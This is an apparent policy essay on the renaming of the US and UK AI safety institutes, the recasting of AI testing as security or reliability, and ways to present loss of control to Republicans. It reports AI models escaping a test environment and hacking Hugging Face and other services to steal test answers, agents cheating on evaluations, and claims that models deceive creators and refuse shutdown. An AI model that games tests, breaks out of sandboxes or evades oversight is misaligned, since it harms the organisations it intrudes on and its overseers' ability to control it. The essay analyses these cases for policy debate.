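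Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made much the same point on 30 June. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's new role and asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". Using the language of leadership, he wrote that CAISI had shown publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones and had found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, which helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He added that open findings help other researchers and the makers of benchmarks. The language of leadership can thus be used to argue for openness as well as secrecy, at least where the findings favour American companies.

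The pause lasted beyond the summer. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

The institute's web page does not quite fit that account. In November the institute, by then NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, a week after the report of the pause, so CAISI must have done the assessment and posted at least a notice of it while the instruction was supposedly in force.

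Two explanations would reconcile these facts. Officials may have relaxed the pause for a time, since they had tied it to putting the June order into effect, or the pause may have allowed assessments of Chinese models. The second seems likelier because both 2026 model assessments in NIST's listings, of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, concern Chinese models, and publicising the weaknesses of adversaries' systems is close to the task Lutnick had set. The pattern may also exist because a report on an open-weight model doesn't reveal anything a company has shared in confidence.

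The Associated Press was right about the main change, though "stopped" was a little too strong. The institute can still tell the public about the faults of a Chinese model, but its findings on unreleased models from the five American developers go to officials.

### Directors, and a line to the White House

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. Fall replaced him and left in July, as Axios reported in *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had been sworn in less than three weeks before as head of NIST, a much larger agency, and he has done both jobs since, which puts him in a weak position to defend CAISI.

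White House officials became more involved with the institute in the meantime. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report by The Information, a technology news site. According to that report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute about six months earlier, and the administration now planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

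Some critics worry that findings might be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group on science and security policy, told the Associated Press she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think working close to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

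The institute's independence was already limited, because its director served under a Cabinet secretary who had just shown that he could remove a director within days. The new arrangement limits it further by putting the testers under officials with other aims. Kratsios promotes American AI abroad, and Cairncross reportedly helped to stop the public reports. Nobody has produced a case in which either man changed a finding, but most findings are unpublished, so an outsider would have no way to notice if one did.

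### "Super intelligence"

The third name came from President Trump. Protests over data centres and fears about jobs had made AI unpopular, and he had been polling his followers on Truth Social, his social network, about a new word for it. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". In the same speech, according to Walker's *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"* (2026), he compared warnings about AI to a hoax and said the government would "encourage" super intelligence, "not rein it in". He then asked his followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

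Trump signed the order on 29 September, hours after a White House lunch on AI risks with nearly two dozen technology leaders, according to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The copy he posted also bore the signatures of six of them, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and they "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the rule applies. The rule applies only as far as the law permits. It does not change the wording of statutes or of existing regulations, contracts and grants, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026).

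The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter predicts whether a message is junk, so it now counts as Super Intelligence. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition, along with any changes to existing statutes and further executive action. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the change, put the deadline at 28 November. Eight days after it, Newsweek was still giving the existing definition as the order's meaning.

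"Superintelligence", usually one word, already had a meaning in the technology industry. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes it as a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. Walker pointed out the overlap with the official usage on the day of the UN speech. The most serious warnings concern superintelligence in the older sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are in every field. A federal official who wants to discuss that warning can no longer use the obvious word without ambiguity, because the official usage also covers spam filters.

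Legislators have the same difficulty. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In the industry's sense of the word, the ban would stop companies from building a kind of system that may not exist yet, but under the order's definition it would cover nearly all the AI in use. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that meet or come close to the old standard.

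The White House argues for the change by saying that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use, which is true of the most capable ones. Trump himself said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful, and an official name reserved for the most capable systems might have helped people think about their dangers. But the order applies the name to every system, so it cannot help in that way.

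The new name barely changed the institute's mission. The text on NIST's page matches Lutnick's statement of June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre must still concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and it must now ensure American dominance of international SI standards. The only other visible edits replace references to one of NIST's laboratories with "NIST staff". The new name may still be a nuisance, because NIST works on voluntary standards with industry and foreign partners who say "AI". Wiley warns of a gap between federal wording and the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advises companies to prepare for two vocabularies that may not always refer to the same systems.

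Compliance has been uneven, though it improved during October. On October 2 the government's site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By October 29 the site was titled SI.gov and no longer used "AI". Inside the Suits, which made these checks, notes that the order gives agencies no deadline for switching, so using "AI" on a page does not violate it. The White House fact sheet on the order referred to the previous administration's "SI policies" but kept the title "America's AI Action Plan".

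By 6 December, Giella found that officials were mostly complying, though both terms still appeared at some of the largest agencies. A State Department page introduced Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science to 12 projects, six of which had "AI" in their names. CAISSI's page still carried a blog post about cheating on "AI agent evaluations". Trump has no authority over the word outside the executive branch, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

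### The five points applied to the American institute

The range of hazards covered clearly narrowed. NIST dropped fairness from its partners' terms in March 2025, and in June Lutnick limited the new centre's focus to demonstrable risks, giving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as examples. The mission does not mention loss of control, which the British institute kept as a line of research. The post on cheating suggests that American staff still study some bad behaviour that involves no attacker, such as an agent cheating on a test.

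**Legal force.** The renamings did not reduce the institute's legal powers, because it had none. The Associated Press compared it with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. Of these, CAISSI can only do the testing, and only if the AI developer agrees. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would check on them.

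The institute has gained more access to models through pre-deployment testing agreements with five of the leading American developers, up from two. Any of these developers could presumably withdraw, but none has yet done so publicly.

The greatest loss is in the publication of findings, and the change of name did not cause it. The institute published dozens of evaluations over a year under the name CAISI. Officials then stopped nearly all publication with an instruction unrelated to the name, in the same season as an order with "security" in its title. If security language did harm here, it did so by making secrecy seem the natural way to handle results.

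The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and it has lost staff as well as directors. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, an unusual request from a company that the institute exists to test. The institute escaped the cuts of early 2025, but the United States has announced no equivalent of the £120 million that the British Treasury announced in October 2026. Each new agreement gives the staff another developer's models to test, and they must also keep up with Chinese models.

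## How advocates describe the same measure as security, reliability or leadership

While officials were renaming the institutes, the groups that had lobbied for them were rewriting their arguments. An advocate who does this requests the same policy but cites a different harm that it would prevent. This leads to other changes, often unintended. Different experts judge how serious the new harm is, and a different government agency handles it, with staff who have their own habits. Opponents also need new objections, because their old ones concerned the old harm.

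*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example that helps explain why relabeling a measure changes which experts are involved. A checksum, a number calculated from the text of a message, shows whether noise on the line has garbled it. Someone who alters the message on purpose can attach a new checksum to match, so stopping that person requires a code that depends on a secret key. Engineers who study noise work on accidental errors, while cryptographers work on deliberate tampering. Similarly, an advocate who starts calling model testing a security measure instead of a safety measure gives more say to intelligence officers and less to people who study accidents.

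### One request and four arguments for it

Suppose an advocate wants a rule that companies must give independent testers six weeks with each new frontier model, and fix any serious fault they find, before releasing it. The advocate can argue for this rule in four ways without changing its text.

The original argument for outside testing was about safety. It held that a company's own engineers can't predict everything their model will do, so outsiders should look for hazards before the model is widely used. Once millions of people are using it, it may tell a diabetic to take the wrong dose of insulin, mark down women who apply for jobs, help somebody make a pathogen, or act in ways that nobody can stop in time. This argument includes every hazard that governments listed in 2023, but a listener who thinks one of them is political may reject the whole list.

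The security argument is about adversaries. A model can find software flaws as readily for a criminal gang as for the software's owner, and a hostile state may steal the model. Advocates therefore argue that weapons specialists should learn what a model can do before such people get hold of it. This argument covers weapons, cyberattacks, theft and tampering. It leaves out the insulin and job application cases, because nobody intended harm. It covers loss of control only if advocates can persuade people to see the model itself as an adversary, as some have tried to persuade Republicans to do.

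Advocates who argue from reliability are addressing buyers, such as a hospital or bank that wants to know how often a system fails, in what circumstances, and whether the next update will change that. This argument again covers the insulin case and, at least if the employer wants the best applicant, the hiring tool. It also brings back some of loss of control, since nobody can depend on a system that ignores instructions. It no longer covers misuse, because a model that gives a terrorist clear and accurate help every time is perfectly reliable. It may also leave out harm to people other than the buyer, since a sales system that talks lonely people into spending their savings does what its owner paid for.

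Finally, advocates can argue that testing supports American leadership. Foreign customers will prefer American AI if they trust it, and because American models are ahead, testing them shows officials what Chinese models will soon be able to do. This argument covers hazards that would drive customers away from American companies or reveal something about a rival, such as faults in exported products, stolen weights and hidden behaviour in Chinese models. It leaves out harms that customers abroad don't notice or don't mind. Opponents can also use leadership to argue against testing. If they show that six weeks of testing lets a Chinese company catch up by six weeks, an advocate who has relied on leadership alone has no reply.

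| Argument | Whose judgement counts | Likely agency | First objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI researchers, safety engineers, doctors, social scientists | NIST, with health and consumer regulators | The list of harms is vague or political |
| Security | Weapons scientists, hackers, intelligence officers | NSA, Energy and Defense Departments | Attackers will use another model |
| Reliability | Test engineers, auditors | NIST, sector regulators, purchasing offices | Customers can test products themselves |
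| Leadership | Trade officials, analysts of Chinese technology | Commerce Department, White House | Testing slows American companies only |

The choice of agency can change what an advocate gets. In June 2026, Trump assigned the testing of AI models' hacking abilities to the NSA and others, and the testing became largely secret. An advocate who had argued for both tests and public reports as security measures would have got the tests but not most of the reports.

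### What advocates wrote to the White House in March 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on the action plan that Trump had ordered. The consultation closed on 15 March, about a month after Vance's speech, so the replies show which words advocates expected the new administration to accept at that time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) made the case for the AI Safety Institute twice in its 26 recommendations, which it arranged under the three goals in Trump's January order. The first recommendation, under national security, was for the institute to keep the White House informed about biological and cyber dangers, and to evaluate foreign models such as DeepSeek R1 so that officials could judge the state of America's lead. The twentieth, under economic competitiveness, was to fund the institute so that the country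 could take "a decisive lead" in AI reliability. The group argued that businesses will fully embrace AI only when it can reliably avoid major errors, and that the necessary breakthroughs might come from China, which had founded a counterpart to the institute and staffed it with "top talent". The group also placed two familiar safety proposals under reliability, a confidential channel for reporting dangerous behaviour by AI and protection for whistleblowers. None of the 26 recommendations concerns discrimination.

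The Center for AI Policy, another Washington advocacy group, asked for independent testing of advanced AI under a new name, "third-party national security audits". Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), published on 11 March, called these audits the administration's top priority. The group still described a broad range of hazards. It called present AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable", said that models deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down, and warned that a total loss of control could kill millions of people. It also used "security" and "safety" almost interchangeably. According to the response, the audits would let agencies verify the "security" of leading American technologies. According to the group's press release the next day, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), they would verify the "safety" of those technologies.

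Anthropic (2025) opened its submission of 6 March by supporting efforts to strengthen America's "dominance and leadership" in AI. It asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and to build the capacity to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national security risks. As evidence, it reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. It added that companies like itself should have to test for such risks if there is evidence that they are critical. The submission came closest to raising loss of control in the last item of a list about protecting laboratories from theft, which requested a study of how to ensure "sufficient control over and security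 of highly agentic models", meaning models that act on their own for long periods.

According to *America crafts an AI action plan*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, the word "safety" appeared once each in the submissions from OpenAI and Google, both more than a dozen pages long, and not at all in Meta's. Platformer reported that Anthropic used the word only in connection with the AI Safety Institute, though a footnote in Anthropic's submission also cites the *International AI Safety Report*. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter. OpenAI quoted Trump's order and Vance's Paris speech at the top of its submission and then turned to the Chinese Communist Party. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reported that OpenAI also proposed that the AI Safety Institute might focus more on national security and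 competitiveness.

Some groups changed their wording less. In the quotations collected by Just Security, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted to "preserve but refocus" the institute and still described its job as developing safety standards. It argued that without federal standards the states would write conflicting rules, a case that could appeal to business. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, kept privacy and discrimination on its list of risks and asked NIST to assess whether AI systems are fair as well as whether they work. Its *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025) also used the vocabulary of reliability, arguing that valid and reliable systems lead to greater trust and adoption. A test that measures the wrong thing is invalid, so this wording leaves room for complaints about biased software. New America (2025), a think tank, still described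 the purpose of its technology programmes in terms of equitable opportunity and fundamental rights.

Advocates of mandatory testing and companies opposed to it could both use the phrase "national security testing". *The Elite Eight*, published by the Center for AI Policy on 26 March 2025, listed eight "AI safety ideas" with broad support, keeping the old term. At the top of the list was a rule that every model above a certain capability must pass an independent evaluation before release. The paper named Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among the supporters of the concept. Google, as quoted, supported identifying capabilities that raise national security risks and promoting "standardized industry protocols". The Forum wanted the government to continue its national security testing. Neither quotation endorses requiring models to pass a test before release.

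### Comments on the new names, and words for other audiences

After the British renaming in February 2025, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the work had to go on whatever the institute was called, and told MacKenzie that "security and safety are issues that go hand in hand". When the American institute became CAISI in June, he again welcomed the survival of its core mission and asked for "sufficient resources and authority". But MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he now praised the administration for understanding that "innovation and security must go hand in hand", and he did not mention safety. The change appears in only two press statements, made four months apart.

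The Center for AI Policy was more worried. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the British announcement, it said that a name change alone might mean nothing and that American officials could copy it if they liked. It objected to a remit that covered only harms with a clear perpetrator, which it compared to ignoring an airplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is. It warned that AI systems might malfunction in electricity grids, financial markets or battles without anyone intending harm. The group was too pessimistic about Britain, whose institute went on studying loss of control. Its warning fits the American mission of June 2025 better, because Lutnick's examples of risks were all things that attackers do.

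The Center also gave two reasons for the change: American policymakers increasingly treat technology as a form of national power, and some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. It pointed out that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese official could not have made the British change.

OpenAI kept using the word "safety" in public. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. "Safe," "safety" and related words appeared 384 times in 2023, 687 times in 2024, and 322 times in 2025 through July. At that rate, the 2025 total would be roughly 550, lower than in 2024 but well above 2023. These raw counts depend partly on how much the company published. Still, OpenAI was choosing its words to suit the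 reader, since it used the word hundreds of times on its website and only once in a long letter to the White House.

When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic publicly praised it for strengthening "safety testing and security coordination". Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonprofit, used newer terms. The institute's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), submitted in March, promised ways to build trust in American AI and deny advantages to adversaries, and in July an IAPS researcher asked for more "AI security and reliability research". The term "AI safety" also survived as the name of a field, as in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 announcement of a new group of fellows, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

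### Reliability in the Action Plan

"Security" attracted more attention, but "reliability" may better describe much of what "safety" used to cover. Republicans were also using the word before Vance went to Paris. Late in 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced a bill that would have renamed the American institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

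*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, opens with a "race to achieve global dominance", and most of it is about building and selling AI. But one section is called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability means working out why a model produced a particular answer, and robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change or somebody tries to trick it. The section acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" (White House, 2025). Engineers often can't explain an output, so they can't easily predict what a system will do next, which makes it hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

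The plan recommended a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also recommended including these subjects in the national research strategy and holding hackathons where academics would test systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security flaws. The stated reason is that an army cannot rely on a machine it does not understand. The section gives no budget, but it covers much the same ground as the alignment and control research that safety advocates had been asking governments to fund.

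The plan's next section describes testing in terms of reliability. It calls evaluations the industry's way of assessing "performance and reliability", and recommends that regulators over time explore using them when they apply existing law to AI. It asks CAISI to publish guidelines for agencies to test the systems they buy, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. Elsewhere, the plan calls for military AI to be "secure and reliable", and for any AI in safety-critical uses to include instruments that detect a change in performance. For the most dangerous abilities, it uses the language of security and leadership. It recommends that CAISI test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks in partnership with their developers, because American models are "a preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

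The plan, annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also blames slow adoption of AI in sectors such as health care partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. If that is right, a company that wants to sell AI to hospitals has a reason to support independent testing. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, made the same point about the armed forces. He wrote that AI has enormous potential in military and intelligence work if it is reliable, and that the government, as a customer, can send "a demand signal" for systems that people can interpret and control. Military users had reason to care about reliability. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, noted that language models "hallucinate" in unpredictable ways and that a recent Marine Corps field manual had warned about trusting them even when the stakes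 are low.

People with little else in common welcomed this part of the plan. In a later post, Americans for Responsible Innovation placed it "at the heart" of the plan. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI thought each of the three research recommendations would probably help with the security of frontier AI. The article *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, went further and included interpretability among the areas where the plan left gaps and the federal government might need to do more.

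Describing a measure in terms of reliability does not always protect it. America's AI Action Plan also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. That instruction would have stood even if an advocate had, in good faith, described bias as a reliability problem.

### The safety engineers' objection

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants object to all four arguments, including the original one. Heidy Khlaaf, who made the AI Now Institute's criticism of the British renaming, and her colleague Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the field called "AI safety" had already taken over the vocabulary of an older discipline and stripped it of its meaning. In that discipline, safety means preventing a system from endangering its surroundings, even when the hazard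 comes from the system's purpose. A targeting system, for example, can do exactly what its users specified and still hit civilians.

Engineers establish safety by writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. A general test of what a language model can do is closer to certifying vehicles in general. If a model passes a biology exam, officials learn very little about how it will perform in a hospital pharmacy.

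The engineers also use numerical limits. One common scale, the safety integrity level, sets how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. Level 1, the lowest, allows it to fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and level 4 allows 0.001% to 0.01%. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 10% therefore takes about 30 trials without a failure, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000, all under conditions like those of the real job. If the job or the model changes, the tester has to start again. Six weeks of general testing before release would not provide enough such trials for every use that customers later find.

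On who should set risk limits, Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable with the risks of ordinary life. He thought engineers should measure a risk and society, through its democratic institutions, should decide how much of it to accept. AI companies now do both when they write their own thresholds for dangerous abilities.

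Khlaaf and Myers West also reply to Vance's line about hand-wringing and reliable power plants. They argue that power plants are reliable largely because engineers worried about safety for decades. They also think the AI field's habit of using "safety" for speculative dangers made it easier for Vance to treat the word as empty.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue convincingly against putting a general-purpose model in a weapon or a pharmacy because it did well on a benchmark. Their case against testing for misuse is weaker. A pathogen is equally deadly whatever product the model came in, so testers can usefully check whether a model would help make one before anybody has chosen an application. One clear success is enough to alarm them, without 30,000 trials. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful if testers bring systematic safety thinking to them. They are less convincing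 when they set aside worries about autonomous behaviour as speculation, because staff of the American institute have since written about AI agents that cheat on their tests.

### Is the rewording worth it?

The simplest argument for rewording is that "security" is more accurate. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are security problems in the ordinary sense of the word, and "safety" was never a very good name for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation told the White House that these were the most plausible catastrophic risks of the next four years, and an advocate who agrees is describing the danger accurately by calling it a security problem.

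The other argument for the new wording is that officials who would not meet anyone about "AI safety" might talk about DeepSeek or the power grid. The outcome is consistent with this, since the plan gave CAISI the lead in testing frontier models and Anthropic found many of its own suggestions in it. But Commerce had already kept the institute and its testing work in June, and companies that profit from lighter regulation were also asking for national security tests. Nobody can say how the same requests would have fared under the old wording, because the groups that wanted testing most had largely stopped using it.

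Critics object that dropping the old terms also drops the hazards they covered. The submissions partly support this, since none of the 26 recommendations addresses discrimination. Defenders can reply that the new terms cover more than they seem to. The Center for AI Policy, for example, included deception and loss of control in its case for national security audits. This approach depends on officials reading the whole case. Lutnick kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks and did not mention the rest.

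Critics also say that rewording reduces trust. In *OpenAI #11*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disliked how "aggressively" Anthropic had pushed existential risk aside, and called what remained a "least you can do" agenda, though one with many thoughtful details. He was harsher about OpenAI, which he accused of going "full jingoism in the first paragraph". Platformer's comparison to hiding a pill in peanut butter raises a different worry, that officials will feel tricked when they notice. This seems the lesser danger, because Anthropic described the weapons risk in a public letter and its reasons were presumably sincere. People who share its deeper worries have more cause for complaint, because they can't tell whether the company left those worries out as a tactic or had stopped giving them much weight.

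An advocate can reduce both drawbacks by giving several reasons for the same request, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did when it argued for the institute once on security grounds and once on reliability grounds. An official who did not care about reliability could still have agreed because of security, but would then have had no reason to protect the parts of the work that only the reliability argument supported.

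## Presenting loss of control to Republicans as a national security threat

Advocates can call biological weapons or cyberattacks a security problem with little loss of meaning, because people use them on purpose. Loss of control is much harder to describe this way, because security language implies an enemy. Here the hazard is the AI system itself, which may come from an American company whose engineers meant no harm, leaving intelligence agencies no plot to uncover.

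Many officials also found the subject fanciful. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) quote Peter Wallich, formerly of AISI, as saying that until recently people had often dismissed it as science fiction. They add that some of the loudest warnings came from the companies selling the models, and that many listeners took these for advertising because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. Advocates who wanted Republicans to listen therefore tried to connect loss of control to threats that defence officials already guard against.

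### A rogue system as an intruder or an insider

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test OpenAI was giving them, and carried out tens of thousands of automated actions. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, says they roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four public services, which would have been a felony if a human had done it.

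The argument rests on that comparison. Network defenders have to stop intrusions whatever the motive, including any that software carries out without a human directing it. Advocates can make this case without a theory of what a machine wants, and the problem would fall to agencies that already hunt hackers.

Another version of the argument treats the AI system as an insider threat. A company gives an AI agent passwords and access to files, much as it would a new employee. Security offices already manage employees they can't fully trust by limiting what each person can reach, keeping records and canceling access at the first sign of trouble. Sridhar Iyer of the security firm Versa told Kahn and Forlini that such controls must sit outside the model and work regardless of its instructions.

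Fear of prison may deter a human insider, such as a spy or a thief, but nobody can jail a model, so the law has to decide which people answer for what it does. Insiders are also usually few and act separately, whereas a company may be running thousands of copies of a model, and if one has a dangerous flaw, they all do.

A larger problem is that the argument leads to tighter security measures. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, strongly suspected that a control failure in OpenAI's own testing laboratory caused the July breach. An official who agrees with him can treat the breach as one company's poor security and never ask whether people could contain a much more capable system.

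### A rival's uncontrolled system as a threat to America

Advocates can also describe an accident that starts abroad. A Chinese company rushing to catch up might skip precautions and lose control of a system that then spreads across borders. Washington can't regulate that company, so it needs to be able to detect such a system and respond to it. The hazard is still one in which nobody intends harm, but a Republican can take it seriously without criticising an American firm.

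This argument's weak premise is that China is the careless party. American laboratories are in a hurry too, and the known cases of 2026 were theirs. In August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their test models had hacked other organisations.

The argument also invites the wrong remedy. Officials who hear about a threat from China may decide to deny it chips or to build faster. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) describes a June 2026 hearing at which Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members called for a vote on a bill to keep advanced chips from reaching China. Export controls may slow a Chinese laboratory, but they don't make its systems or anyone else's easier to control. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential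 AI Risks* (2026) makes the sharper criticism that an administration that treats American primacy as a security imperative can oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. Building first would reduce the danger of a runaway Chinese system only if the American system stayed under control and could stop the Chinese one.

### A weapon its commander cannot trust

The commander's argument for reliability is that an army needs weapons that do what officers order. The White House had accepted this argument in the AI Action Plan, which put the research programme on control under DARPA. Congress moved in the same direction with the defence authorisation act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to form a committee on the future of advanced AI.

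John McGuire, a Republican congressman from Virginia, raised a military version of this fear at a House roundtable in April 2026. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, he worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own conclusion about what was moral.

This is literally a loss of control, since people would no longer be directing the system. The obvious fix for McGuire's problem is a more obedient model, but some safety researchers would like models to refuse unlawful orders. Both sides could support a "control" programme and then disagree about what it should produce.

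The argument also covers only what the armed forces buy. Wallich pointed out that most existing AI regulation leaves out the models that companies run internally, and the July breach began in an internal test. Even in defense, Kahn and Forlini note, governments have no clear rules about the safeguards they need when they give AI agents access to sensitive military and intelligence systems.

### Deterrence between states

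The most ambitious restatement treats the whole problem as one of deterrence. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" in the industry's sense rather than that of Trump's later order. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the logic again that September when they answered critics:

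1. A state with sole possession of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might become able to ignore its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Rivals could not trust it to hold back. Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.
3. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. It could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.
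4. A recursion is also a likely way to lose control, because the systems would design their successors with little human oversight.
5. Rivals therefore have reason to stop a recursion whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.
6. They have the means to do so. The data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.
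7. A government that expects sabotage has reason not to bid for dominance at all.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to wreck a rival's project before the rival can finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. To make the threat less likely to start a war, they want states to discuss red lines, allow inspections and agree on a ladder of responses that would begin with covert sabotage and could end with missile strikes on data centres.

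Most critics accept that states would be alarmed but doubt that the threat would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, tested the proposal against seven conditions in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It must be impossible to take the forbidden step without crossing the red line. The other side must know where the line is and be able to see it being crossed. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threat must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the threatened state must care about costs.

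MIRI's main doubt was about using fully automated research as the red line. That point is close to the last possible moment to act, and AI's share of the research grows gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a laboratory crosses it. Later events support this. In November 2026, the British institute's directors told Burnham that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and no government treated this as crossing a line.

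Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. That is a fair point about vagueness, but a power cut is easy to notice, while a foreign government may not know what a data centre is computing.

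*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little physical evidence. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The article warns that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or could miss a new design and lose everything.

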